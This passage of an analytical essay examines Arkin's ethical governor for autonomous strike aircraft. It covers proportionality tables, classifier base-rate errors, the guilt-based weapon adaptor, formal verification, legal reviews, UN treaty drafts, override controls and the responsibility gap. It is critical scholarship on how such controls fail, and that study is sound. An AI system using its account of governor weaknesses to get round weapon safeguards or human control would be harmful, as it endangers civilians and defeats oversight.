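For a harder case, suppose a GBU-12 would land 800 feet, or about 240 metres, from a hospital. By the designers' figures, the building is outside the bomb's 500-foot structural radius, but the patients are well inside its 2,000-foot non-combatant radius.

In the second scenario, the governor rejected a release point because the area of structural damage covered the hospital. Under that test, a bomb landing 800 feet from the hospital violates no prohibition. The patients then count only as expected casualties, and the table determines how many are acceptable. At necessity 2, the governor would block the shot if it rated their deaths as medium damage, but at necessity 5 it would allow the shot regardless of how many deaths it predicted.

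Treating the patients this way may be lawful. The law forbids attacking the hospital itself, but the proportionality rule generally governs incidental deaths from an attack on something nearby. However, that rule applies to every target, no matter how important, and the table allows any amount of harm at level 5.

The estimator must also count people who are out of sight. In the convoy scenario, the published account lists only the taxi's occupants as likely casualties, although the hospital and the flats were close by. If the bomb's radii were those in the table, either both buildings were more than 2,000 feet from the impact or the estimate left out the people indoors. Leaving out people indoors might be partly justified, because walls protect them from some of a bomb's effects, but a force that approved this software would need to know whether the estimate did so.

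One remedy is to test the hospital against the non-combatant radius. That radius is four times as long, so the governor would block the bomb over an area sixteen times as large around each hospital. In a city with several hospitals, the aircraft could hardly use the bomb at all. That may be the right result for a weapon with a casualty radius of 2,000 feet.

### When half the targets are civilians

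The most serious weakness is in the first test. Take an illustrative town with 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time about combatants and 95% of the time about civilians. On average, it gives these results:

| | Classified as combatants | Classified as civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Civilians | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

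Half of the 95 people the software classifies as combatants are civilians. It misclassifies only a small share of civilians, but there are nineteen civilians for every combatant. If 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, only 5% of those it classified as combatants would be civilians. Software with the same accuracy is therefore far more dangerous in a market than on a front line that civilians have left.

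This affects what λ means. Suppose engineers trained the software on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and it gives a man λ = 0.95. A combatant is then nineteen times as likely as a civilian to produce what the camera recorded. But civilians in the town outnumber combatants by nineteen to one, so the real chance that he is a combatant is 50%, even though he passes the test with τ at 0.95.

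Staff set τ separately for each mission, so they could raise it for the town. They would need a threshold of about 0.997 to make the real chance 95%, but to calculate that threshold they have to know what share of the people in view are combatants, which may change when a school lets out. A second sensor also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 95% of the people whom both classify as combatants really are combatants. In practice, the errors may well not be independent, because two cameras can both mistake the same shovel for a rifle.

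The later tests won't catch a civilian misclassified as a target. He satisfies "target identified" and may satisfy the obligation to attack. He also isn't counted as a civilian casualty, so the estimate of collateral damage is too low. The problem is much smaller for tanks, which civilians rarely drive. It is worst for groups of people on foot, which the simulated aircraft had permission to attack.

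### Whether proportionality is a sum

A perfect classifier would not remove the legal objection that proportionality can't be calculated, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, and two reasonable commanders may disagree. On this view, the table only records a judgement that a designer made in advance for a category of target, without knowing who would be in the taxi or whether this particular convoy still mattered. Even Musandu, who favours autonomous weapons, leaves military necessity and overall proportionality to the people who deploy them.

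Arkin replies that the law is less obscure than this suggests. In an interview published by Fondazione Bassetti, he said that it "clearly delineates what is acceptable and what is unacceptable", and that the hard part is seeing through the fog of war. According to the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he thinks it is impossible to give machines human moral reasoning any time soon. He recommends limiting them to narrow tasks for which engineers can define the right action, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and protecting a perimeter.

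Besides looking up a limit, the prototype follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths. An older principle excused those deaths as long as the attacker didn't intend them. Arkin and colleagues argue that the prototype's search will consider more options than a typical soldier would.

This is a good argument for the search, because finding the release point with the lowest expected harm is a calculation, and a computer can compare hundreds of points while a pilot considers two or three. It is a poor argument for the table, because the law forbids "excessive" harm, a word that sets no clear threshold. Narrow tasks help when they take place away from civilians. Around a remote base with nobody living nearby, almost no shot would cause collateral damage, so the table hardly matters. Clearing rooms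 is a strange example to include, because there may be a family in the room.

The table has other faults that better values could fix only in part. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, so the extra level changes nothing. The table is also applied to each shot separately, so ten attacks that each cause low damage all pass, even if together they kill more civilians than the whole operation could justify. A force could keep the search but use the table only to block shots above its limits. The governor would send any other shot with expected civilian deaths to a person, who would judge that case. This would take time and need a working radio link, so the aircraft could no longer make every attack on its own.

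### Constraints inside each behaviour

The governor acts after the controller has proposed a shot. In his final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) also recommends "behavioral design that incorporates ethical constraints from the onset". This approach, called ethical behavioural control, works inside the controller.

The controller combines many behaviours, each of which turns something the robot senses into a response. One might keep the aircraft on its route, another might avoid hillsides, and a third might attack convoys. Under behavioural control, engineers write the attack behaviour so that it can produce only permissible responses. For example, it might have no response that releases a bomb when a hospital is within the bomb's radius. The governor would then rarely have to block anything. The demonstrations left this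 layer out and used a controller that attacked every identified enemy. Arkin and colleagues expected a fielded system to constrain the controller as well.

Having both layers makes sense if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one unlawful shot in a hundred, and the misses are independent, both will miss about one in ten thousand. But if both use the same map and it omits a clinic, the second layer will miss the same unlawful shot at the clinic as the first. Engineers should therefore give the layers separate maps and sensors where possible.

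### The ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor acts after a strike and can withdraw weapons for the rest of the mission. It keeps a running number that the designers call guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot doesn't feel anything, and that the number only changes its behaviour. They chose guilt because psychologists describe it as a response to a particular act that leads people to behave differently afterwards. They left out compassion, partly because they lacked a usable model of it, and argued that the law of war already contains much of it in its protections for civilians and the wounded.

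After each attack, the aircraft estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The adaptor compares this with the governor's estimate from before the shot. If the actual damage of any type exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, guilt increases. Criticism from operators can also increase it.

The formula comes from a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The adaptor uses part of it to calculate an amount:

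guilt added = a × (β − θ)

β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + c

new guilt = old guilt + guilt added

Here θ is a threshold that staff set for the robot before the mission, and c is the operator's input. The scaling factor a is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Each n is an amount of harm, and each σ is its weight. The designers say they chose the weights arbitrarily. In their worked example, an aircraft on a mission of medium necessity drops a GBU bomb that is expected to cause no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the aircraft detects that the bomb has badly damaged a civilian building.

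| Harm | Weight σ | Amount n in the example | σ × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

With θ and c at zero, the total is 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. The 1 in the third row means that damage was underestimated by one level, from none to low, even though two people died. The infinite weight means that any friendly casualty raises guilt to its maximum. Zero times infinity is undefined, so the code has to handle the case of no friendly casualties separately.

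Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. In the example, the guilt value of 57.75 exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The aircraft attacks its next target with Hellfires and again kills more civilians than it had estimated, which raises its guilt to the maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon, and the aircraft can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so the weapons stay disabled until a review afterward, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

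This is a sensible precaution against an estimator that is repeatedly wrong. It takes effect during the mission, and it can only make the aircraft less destructive. But the adaptor's own check responds more to the gap between predicted and actual harm than to the harm itself. If the governor predicts ten civilian deaths and ten people die, that check adds no guilt. An estimator that always predicted heavy losses would never trigger it, and the table would allow those losses for targets at necessity 5. The formula also counts military importance twice, because the third and fourth rows already account for the target's necessity before the factor a reduces the total again. On a mission of high necessity, the same two deaths and damaged building would add 38.5.

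The adaptor also depends on somebody finding the dead. In the example, ground forces were near enough to report them. An aircraft operating alone may detect a collapsed roof but not the people under it, and without a report of the deaths, its bombs stay available.

Withdrawing the largest weapons first helps if the aircraft misjudged the size of a blast. If it mistook civilians for soldiers, it will go on making that mistake with smaller weapons until guilt reaches its maximum. The designers intended the post-mission review to find such causes and add new prohibitions, but they had not implemented that part. *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin's summary of the adaptor, reports only simulation results.

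## Testing a governor and approving it for use

The funeral and convoy simulations showed that engineers could build the mechanism. Given correct statements about a scene, the program compared them with its constraints, blocked one attack, found a release point for the other and reported its reasons. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. They also note that the designers assumed accurate target recognition and that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The weapon data were also hypothetical. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the logic can run, but it tells us almost nothing about how often a real aircraft would block the right shots.

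Only the funeral scenario tested whether the governor would block an attack outright, and one correct block is very little evidence about its error rate. A governor that wrongly approved half of all forbidden shots would have an even chance of passing that test. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly approves fewer than one forbidden shot in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases with no wrong approvals (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). The cases would also have to resemble the situations in which the weapon will be used, because tests on a tank in an empty desert would not show how the governor performs in a market.

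An approval would need at least the following:

| Subject | The 2009 demonstration | What an approval would need |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Assumed | Error rates from the real sensors, in places with a similar share of civilians |
| Weapon effects | Hypothetical figures | Measured effects on people outdoors and indoors, and how far the weapon tends to miss |
| Protected sites | A stored set of landmarks | Tests with sites missing from the map or in the wrong place |
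| Rules | Sample constraints | Lawyers' approval of every rule, distance and threshold |
| Conditions | Two scenarios | Smoke, jamming, decoys and an enemy who knows the rules |
| Hardware | A simulated aircraft | Trials on the onboard computer, including what happens if the governor crashes |
| Staff | Not tested | Trials with the people who will enter the settings under time pressure |

The row on recognition matters most, because when civilians greatly outnumber combatants, even accurate software can pick out as many civilians as combatants. The hardware row is easier to overlook. Testers have to confirm that every command to the weapon must pass through the governor, and that the weapon stays locked if the governor does not respond.

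Testers also need to measure how often the governor blocks lawful shots. A governor that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test that counted only approvals of unlawful attacks, but commanders would soon switch it off.

### Searching every state

Trials can only sample the situations a governor may meet, whereas model checking, a form of formal verification, covers every situation in a mathematical model. Engineers describe the program as a set of states, such as "prohibition true, search running, weapon locked", and list the steps that lead from one state to another. They then state a property that must always hold, such as "the weapon never fires while a prohibition is true". The checking software explores every state the program can reach and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of steps that breaks it.

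Checking every possible state works well for a small program. Twenty true-or-false statements have about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Sixty have about 10¹⁸, which would take more than 36 years to check one by one at a billion a second. Checkers use shortcuts that treat many states together, but engineers still have to keep the model small.

One useful property to verify in Arkin's governor would be that the weapon never fires after the search for an acceptable attack has failed. The main 2009 algorithm violates this property because of its missing check. A model checker would have found the fault at once. Neither simulated scenario exposed it, because the funeral scenario never reached the search and the search in the convoy scenario succeeded.

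Model checking is also good at finding timing errors. Suppose a governor checks its prohibitions, then spends two seconds choosing a release point, and an ambulance drives up in that time. If the program doesn't check the prohibitions again, it will release the bomb based on old information. Testers might run hundreds of trials in which nothing arrives at the wrong moment, but the checker tries every order of events in its model, including the one where the ambulance arrives after the check.

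### What a proof about an aircraft proved

The clearest published example is ETHAN, a system that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. Dennis and Fisher assume that earlier testing or verification has made the aircraft's normal operation ethical, but in exceptional circumstances it may need planning software that is hard to verify. That software proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as the rule against colliding with people or one of the Rules of the Air. A separate program, the agent, chooses a plan using an ethical policy that ranks the violations by how bad they are.

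Suppose the aircraft's engine fails and the planner generates two landing paths. One ends on a busy road, where the aircraft would hit people. The other crosses an airfield in breach of the Rules of the Air but hits nobody. If the policy ranks hitting people as worse than breaking those rules, the agent must choose the path across the airfield.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking to prove that the agent obeys its policy and violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse. Nallur describes this as choosing the plan with the fewest violations, which isn't quite the same. A plan that breaks two minor air rules has more violations than a plan that kills one person, but under a sensible policy the agent would choose the first plan.

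The proof is about what the agent believes, and the agent takes the planner's labels as true. If the planner's map shows the busy road as a disused runway, the agent will land there and the theorem will still hold. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the case studies in this field either use very simple methods of gathering evidence or rely on an "oracle", a source that supplies the facts in the right form. The proof also takes the policy as given, so if somebody ranked the principles in the wrong order, the agent would follow that order.

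Nallur objects that the method assumes one foreseen context and only one applicable plan. Nallur is right about the context, since a checker can explore only the states that engineers put in the model. But the second objection seems mistaken, because ETHAN chooses between several plans.

This result is also difficult to apply to weapons. An aircraft without an engine has to come down somewhere, so "the least bad plan available" is a reasonable standard. A weapon can usually hold fire, so engineers would have to prove that it fires only when an attack passes every rule. Proving that it chose the least unlawful of five attacks would not be enough, because all five could be unlawful.

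### Lessons from robots that don't kill

Arkin and Shim later worked on a governor for people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so a carer may miss what they feel and come to treat them badly. According to Dennis and Fisher, the robot detects cues such as raised voices, turns them into logical statements and uses rules to choose a response, such as a spoken remark or a gesture.

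This governor has to start an action, whereas the weapon governor mostly stops one, so its testers must look for times when it should have stepped in and didn't. It has more time to reason than a robot that must prevent an accident, but its evidence is still uncertain. A carer who raises her voice may be angry, or the patient may be hard of hearing. Researchers can try such a robot with volunteers, where a mistake will usually cause only an awkward moment, but nobody can run the equivalent trial of a weapon at a real funeral.

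Even in medicine, researchers haven't always tested their programs with users in a real setting. Nallur describes an early program, never tested this way, that advised nurses on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Researchers have no agreed way to validate machine ethics, so they tend to give the machine a dilemma and see whether it chooses the expected answer. This tests the machine's rules but not whether it perceives a situation correctly. Nallur also discusses a humanoid robot that scored its options by numerical weights, and warns that a typing error could reverse its priorities while leaving the code valid. A force would therefore have to repeat its tests after even small changes to the code.

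DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme in 2024 called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which addresses this lack of a standard. DARPA says the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. The contractors, seven of which DARPA named in December 2024, were to build simulated environments that vary a scenario and make it steadily harder. The programme is meant to produce benchmarks, not weapons or governors.

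Those announcements describe plans rather than results. A scale of difficulty would still be useful, because a governor that passes 99% of easy cases may be worse than one that passes 90% of hard ones. But the scale would not settle who decides which answers are right. If the benchmark's designers and the governor's designers share a mistaken view of proportionality, the governor will score well.

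### Legal review and the Pentagon's own rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine, when studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of its weapons.

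Reviewers of a rifle mostly consider what the bullet does. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to consider how it selects its targets, which depends on settings that staff may change between missions. An aircraft with a certainty threshold of 0.99 is legally different from the same aircraft at 0.70. The review would have to approve a range for each setting, and the software would have to refuse values outside it. Otherwise, the weapon used on a mission could differ from the one the lawyers approved.

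The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

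The 2023 version also requires developers to verify the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A governor could enforce the limits on time and area, and its log could help the testers. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without any other state's agreement, so a developer has to check which version is in force before relying on these terms.

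### The limits in the UN draft

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons that states consider indiscriminate or too injurious. A group of government experts has spent years drafting possible rules. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other such weapons, it lists measures that states "should" take to keep them under human judgement and control:

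- People restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.
- A human assesses the legal obligations, with particular attention to the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
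- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft also covers legal reviews, realistic simulations and new reviews after changes that significantly affect targeting. Arkin's prototype already fits parts of the draft, since it had kill boxes and approved classes of target and could not learn new constraints in flight. The published design does less to limit duration and the number of attacks, though an engineer could easily add a clock and a counter.

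The wording has changed since then. In January, the campaign group Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the experts had deleted a requirement for effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The July draft again contained similar requirements, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A rule-based governor would help with explaining because it can report which constraint blocked a shot, but it cannot show why the perception software mistook a shovel for a rifle.

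The experts agreed a non-binding text on 5 September 2026. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. The December limits may therefore not have survived intact. One change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new wording on the understanding that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Türkiye stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control.

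### The Geneva conference and the Red Cross position

The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 left the experts to recommend, during the new two-year process, whether the instrument should be binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Anews reports that the ICRC also pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

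In its August working paper, the ICRC accepts the July draft as a basis for negotiation but wants two additions. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including any that are triggered by a person's presence or have a target profile that represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

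The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military however they are being used. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it regains its protection when it goes back to carrying passengers. If staff enter the bus as a target in the morning, it may be full of schoolchildren when the weapon reaches it in the afternoon.

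The case for this restriction is strong because it removes many, though not all, of the judgements that software is worst at making. A tank may be parked beside a clinic, for example, so a person or a machine still has to consider the people nearby.

### Limits before launch and checks in flight

People set a limit on the number of attacks before launch, using what they know then, while a governor checks each shot using what its sensors and map show at the time. The two fail in different ways. Suppose that during a long mission the targeting software proposes 200 unlawful attacks and the governor wrongly approves 5% of them, or ten. If the staff have limited the aircraft to two attacks, it can make at most two, however badly its software performs. An aircraft that carries only two missiles has the same limit without any software.

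Limits on area are less secure, because a jammed aircraft may be unable to determine its position. They can also go out of date. If a commander chooses an empty stretch of desert for a one-hour mission and refugees enter it after forty minutes, the limits would still allow an attack there, but a governor with good sensors might stop it. This is the best argument for using both limits and a governor, as Arkin's kill boxes do. People choose the area, and the governor checks that the target is inside it.

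A governor alone doesn't satisfy any of these rules. Article 36 concerns whether the weapon's use would be lawful, and a governor is only part of the evidence for that. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgement in addition to testing. Under the UN draft of December 2025, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. But the draft doesn't clearly require a new human assessment for every attack. A state with a reading like Türkiye's could argue that a commander's assessment before launch, combined with a governor in flight, is enough.

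That argument is weakest when the enemy jams the radio link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that only the instructions given before launch then count as human input, and the operators may have chosen a category of target without ever seeing the object the weapon will hit. At that point, only a governor could check the object. For weapons aimed at people, the ICRC would not accept even a governor that passed every test. Its proposed ban would prohibit the 2009 aircraft from attacking groups of soldiers anywhere, not only in a cemetery.

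## Deciding who answers for what the governor allows

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before deployment, even with lethal autonomous weapons. If a commander's assessment before launch counts as the human judgement behind an attack, someone has to make that assessment and answer for it.

In Arkin's architecture, a program called the responsibility advisor briefs the operator, collects the operator's acceptance of responsibility and manages overrides. Arkin and colleagues wanted it to show who is responsible when a person overrides the governor and the robot then acts unlawfully, and when the robot does something unlawful that nobody intended because someone wrote or applied a constraint badly. The officer who writes the rules of engagement also takes responsibility for them, as does whoever translates them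 into machine-readable form.

### What the operator accepts before launch

The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the advisor checks these with a server.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations to fire, one at a time, and the operator accepts each with a click. After each one it shows related cases from the news, with the laws that apply.
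4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept final responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

The full design is more demanding. For every obligation, the explanation must cover how the force established military necessity, how the robot identifies combatants and how it will keep its response proportionate. Operators would also have to confirm that they had read ethicists' opinions on similar missions.

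None of the prototype's five steps displays the certainty threshold for targets, the protected distance around a landmark or the error rate of the recognition software. An operator could accept every rule on the screen without learning how many of the people the aircraft classifies as combatants are likely to be civilians.

Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing a new user. For the cemetery mission, it displayed both the obligation to fire on the enemy and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The second mission came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb, kills two, and is then told to kill the wounded man. For this mission, the advisor displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners. The trials show that the advisor displayed the right text, but the group left it to later experiments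 to test whether people who read that text follow the law more closely.

### Overriding a block and stopping a shot

The governor's decision sets a single variable, permission to fire, and an override reverses it:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Weapon cannot fire |

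The second row is the dangerous case, in which the governor has blocked an attack, such as the one on the soldiers in the cemetery, and the operator wants to go ahead. The screen lists each prohibition the shot would violate, here the one on cultural property, with the reason and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can ask to see the law itself, and must tick off each violation. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, then sends a separate coded authorisation. The weapon unlocks only when both authorisations arrive in the right order. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities and military lawyers. It also notifies "International Authorities", which few armed forces would accept.

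After an override, the design treats the aircraft as an extension of the soldier, and the people who ordered it take full responsibility. Stopping a shot is much easier, because the operator can do it alone and immediately, without reading any explanation first.

Arkin and colleagues follow Walzer in reserving their override for an "imminent catastrophe", and add that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can err only by not firing. Leaving it out would sometimes prevent a lawful attack, since the governor can be stricter than the law, as with the artillery observer in the monastery tower. But a commander who is sure an attack is lawful could still send a piloted aircraft, whose crew and commander would answer for the attack in the usual way.

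A force that keeps the override has two faults in it to fix. The first is that the report describes the override both as removing particular constraints and as reversing the final permission. If the operator removes only the cultural-property constraint and the governor checks the shot again, it can still block the attack because a school is nearby. Reversing the final permission also overrides the protection for the school.

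Second, the same switch can both stop and permit a shot. Suppose the governor has approved a shot at a truck and the operator presses the override to stop it. An ambulance then pulls up, and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". Under a literal reading of the table, the weapon can now fire. The two-key rule would prevent this only if the software detected that the override had changed direction. A separate stop control that always locks the weapon would be safer.

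The log also needs to cover more than overrides, because the governor will have approved many of the wrongful shots. To investigate those, a force would need the sensor images, the statements on the blackboard, the versions of the map and rules, and the name of whoever last changed each setting.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the problem in 2004:

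1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it.
2. If a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so they lack that control.
3. Therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of its actions.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asked whom we should try for the crime. His argument runs:

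1. A weapon is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it is likely to cause.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the machine to act in ways they had not scripted.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target, much as a soldier might disobey an order.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
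5. Nobody else is available, so using the weapon is wrong.

Arkin and colleagues reply that people can inspect a governor's rules, which do not change during a mission, so the people who designed, deployed and commanded the machine are still responsible. Matthias himself accepted that people can check and correct a machine that stores its facts and rules as symbols.

This answers the objection for the constraints, but not for the recognition software that supplies the facts they are applied to. That software learns from examples and has no list of rules to read. Engineers can stop it from learning in flight and measure how often it errs, but they can't predict which farmer it will mistake for a combatant.

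Few people now try to close the gap in responsibility by blaming the robot. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory note, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) argue that a robot doesn't care about right and wrong, so reprogramming it does not hold it to account. They also point out that a robot may have exact copies. If one aircraft has a faulty constraint, every aircraft with the same software has it too, so whoever approved the constraint is responsible for far more than one soldier's conduct.

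### Bridges, drugs and dogs

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's responsibility gap applies to these weapons. Sparrow had compared robots to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that the adults who arm the children and lead them into battle are plainly responsible for the killings, because they gave a deadly task to someone unfit for it. By the same reasoning, those who deploy a robot that is not quite competent are responsible for its unjust killings.

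The comparison works well against a reckless commander. It works less well if the force tested the weapon honestly and got good results, but the weapon still bombed people who were surrendering. For such cases, Simpson and Müller propose a tolerance level, which is the reliability a system must have, given its cost, its value, and who would suffer if it failed. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years. If a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

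A single failure can't show whether a governor exceeds its permitted error rate, just as one hallucinating patient can't show whether a malaria drug exceeds a permitted rate of one in a thousand. Suppose a force allows its governor to approve up to one in every thousand forbidden shots, and the targeting software proposes 5,000 such shots over a long war. A governor exactly at that limit would approve five on average, and six or more about 38% of the time, so six unlawful strikes would be poor evidence that it was worse than promised.

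Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They therefore disagree with Sparrow about whether every wrongful death needs a culprit. Armies already kill civilians in accidents that are nobody's fault, and most people don't conclude that all artillery is forbidden.

The bridge comparison has two weaknesses, however. Unlike a river acting on a bridge, an enemy will look for the governor's weak points. And a bridge's users mostly live under the government that licenses it, while the people near a target often live in another country and have no say in the permitted error rate. The state that sets that rate benefits if it is high, so outside inspection matters more for weapons than for bridges.

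Other writers place responsibility on the person in charge. *Principles into Practice* takes an analogy from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, in which a dog's owner trains and controls it, and remains accountable if it unexpectedly attacks someone. The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics* similarly treats the commander as the final accountable decision maker. The analogy supports compensation well, since a court can make an owner pay without proving fault. It supports punishment less well, because criminal courts normally look for intent, knowledge or at least serious carelessness, and a commander who stayed within every tested limit may have shown none of these.

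Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, appeals to collective and institutional responsibility. Miller would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but thinks some weapons may be acceptable under restrictive conditions if a human is "on the loop", able to watch and intervene.

These positions fit together better than the debate suggests, because different failures have different causes. A force could settle the main cases before launch:

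| What went wrong | Who answers first | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint allowed what the law forbids | The lawyer and engineer who approved it | Signed approval of that version |
| The map omitted a clinic | The staff who maintain the map | Date and source of each entry |
| Someone lowered the certainty threshold too far | That person and whoever agreed | Log of settings |
| The software erred more often than its tests showed | The developer and the testing authority | Test data and error rates in service |
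| Two people overrode a correct block | Both of them | Log of the override |
| Everything met its specification and a civilian still died | The state that accepted the error rate | The decision to approve the weapon |

The last row shows what remains of the gap. A state can pay compensation, explain its decision and withdraw the weapon, but nobody can imprison it. This won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow that such a death calls for a trial.

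### What a signature is worth

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

With the responsibility advisor, operators could easily end up signing for shots they could not have prevented. An operator can refuse to launch, but a junior soldier may not feel free to refuse a mission that a commander has already approved. The operator can also stop a shot, but only if the radio link works and there is time. If the aircraft fires half a second after the governor gives permission, no one can react that quickly.

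Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how having fewer choices affects an overseer. The task was civilian and involved no governor. In a simulation, 274 participants watched an autonomous delivery drone run into ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds to pick a remedy for each. There were six possible actions, and an AI system either left all six available or narrowed them to four, two or one. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did.

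Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others and saw a weaker link between their conduct and the outcome. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available. Everyone could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants with no real choice did not shift the blame to the developer.

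Faas and colleagues warn that designers may add pseudo-choices to make people feel responsible. A box marked "I accept" is close to a pseudo-choice if the only alternative is to disobey. Ticking it mainly identifies someone to blame unless the operator has seen the error rates, can refuse without penalty, and has a few seconds to stop each shot.

### How people allot blame

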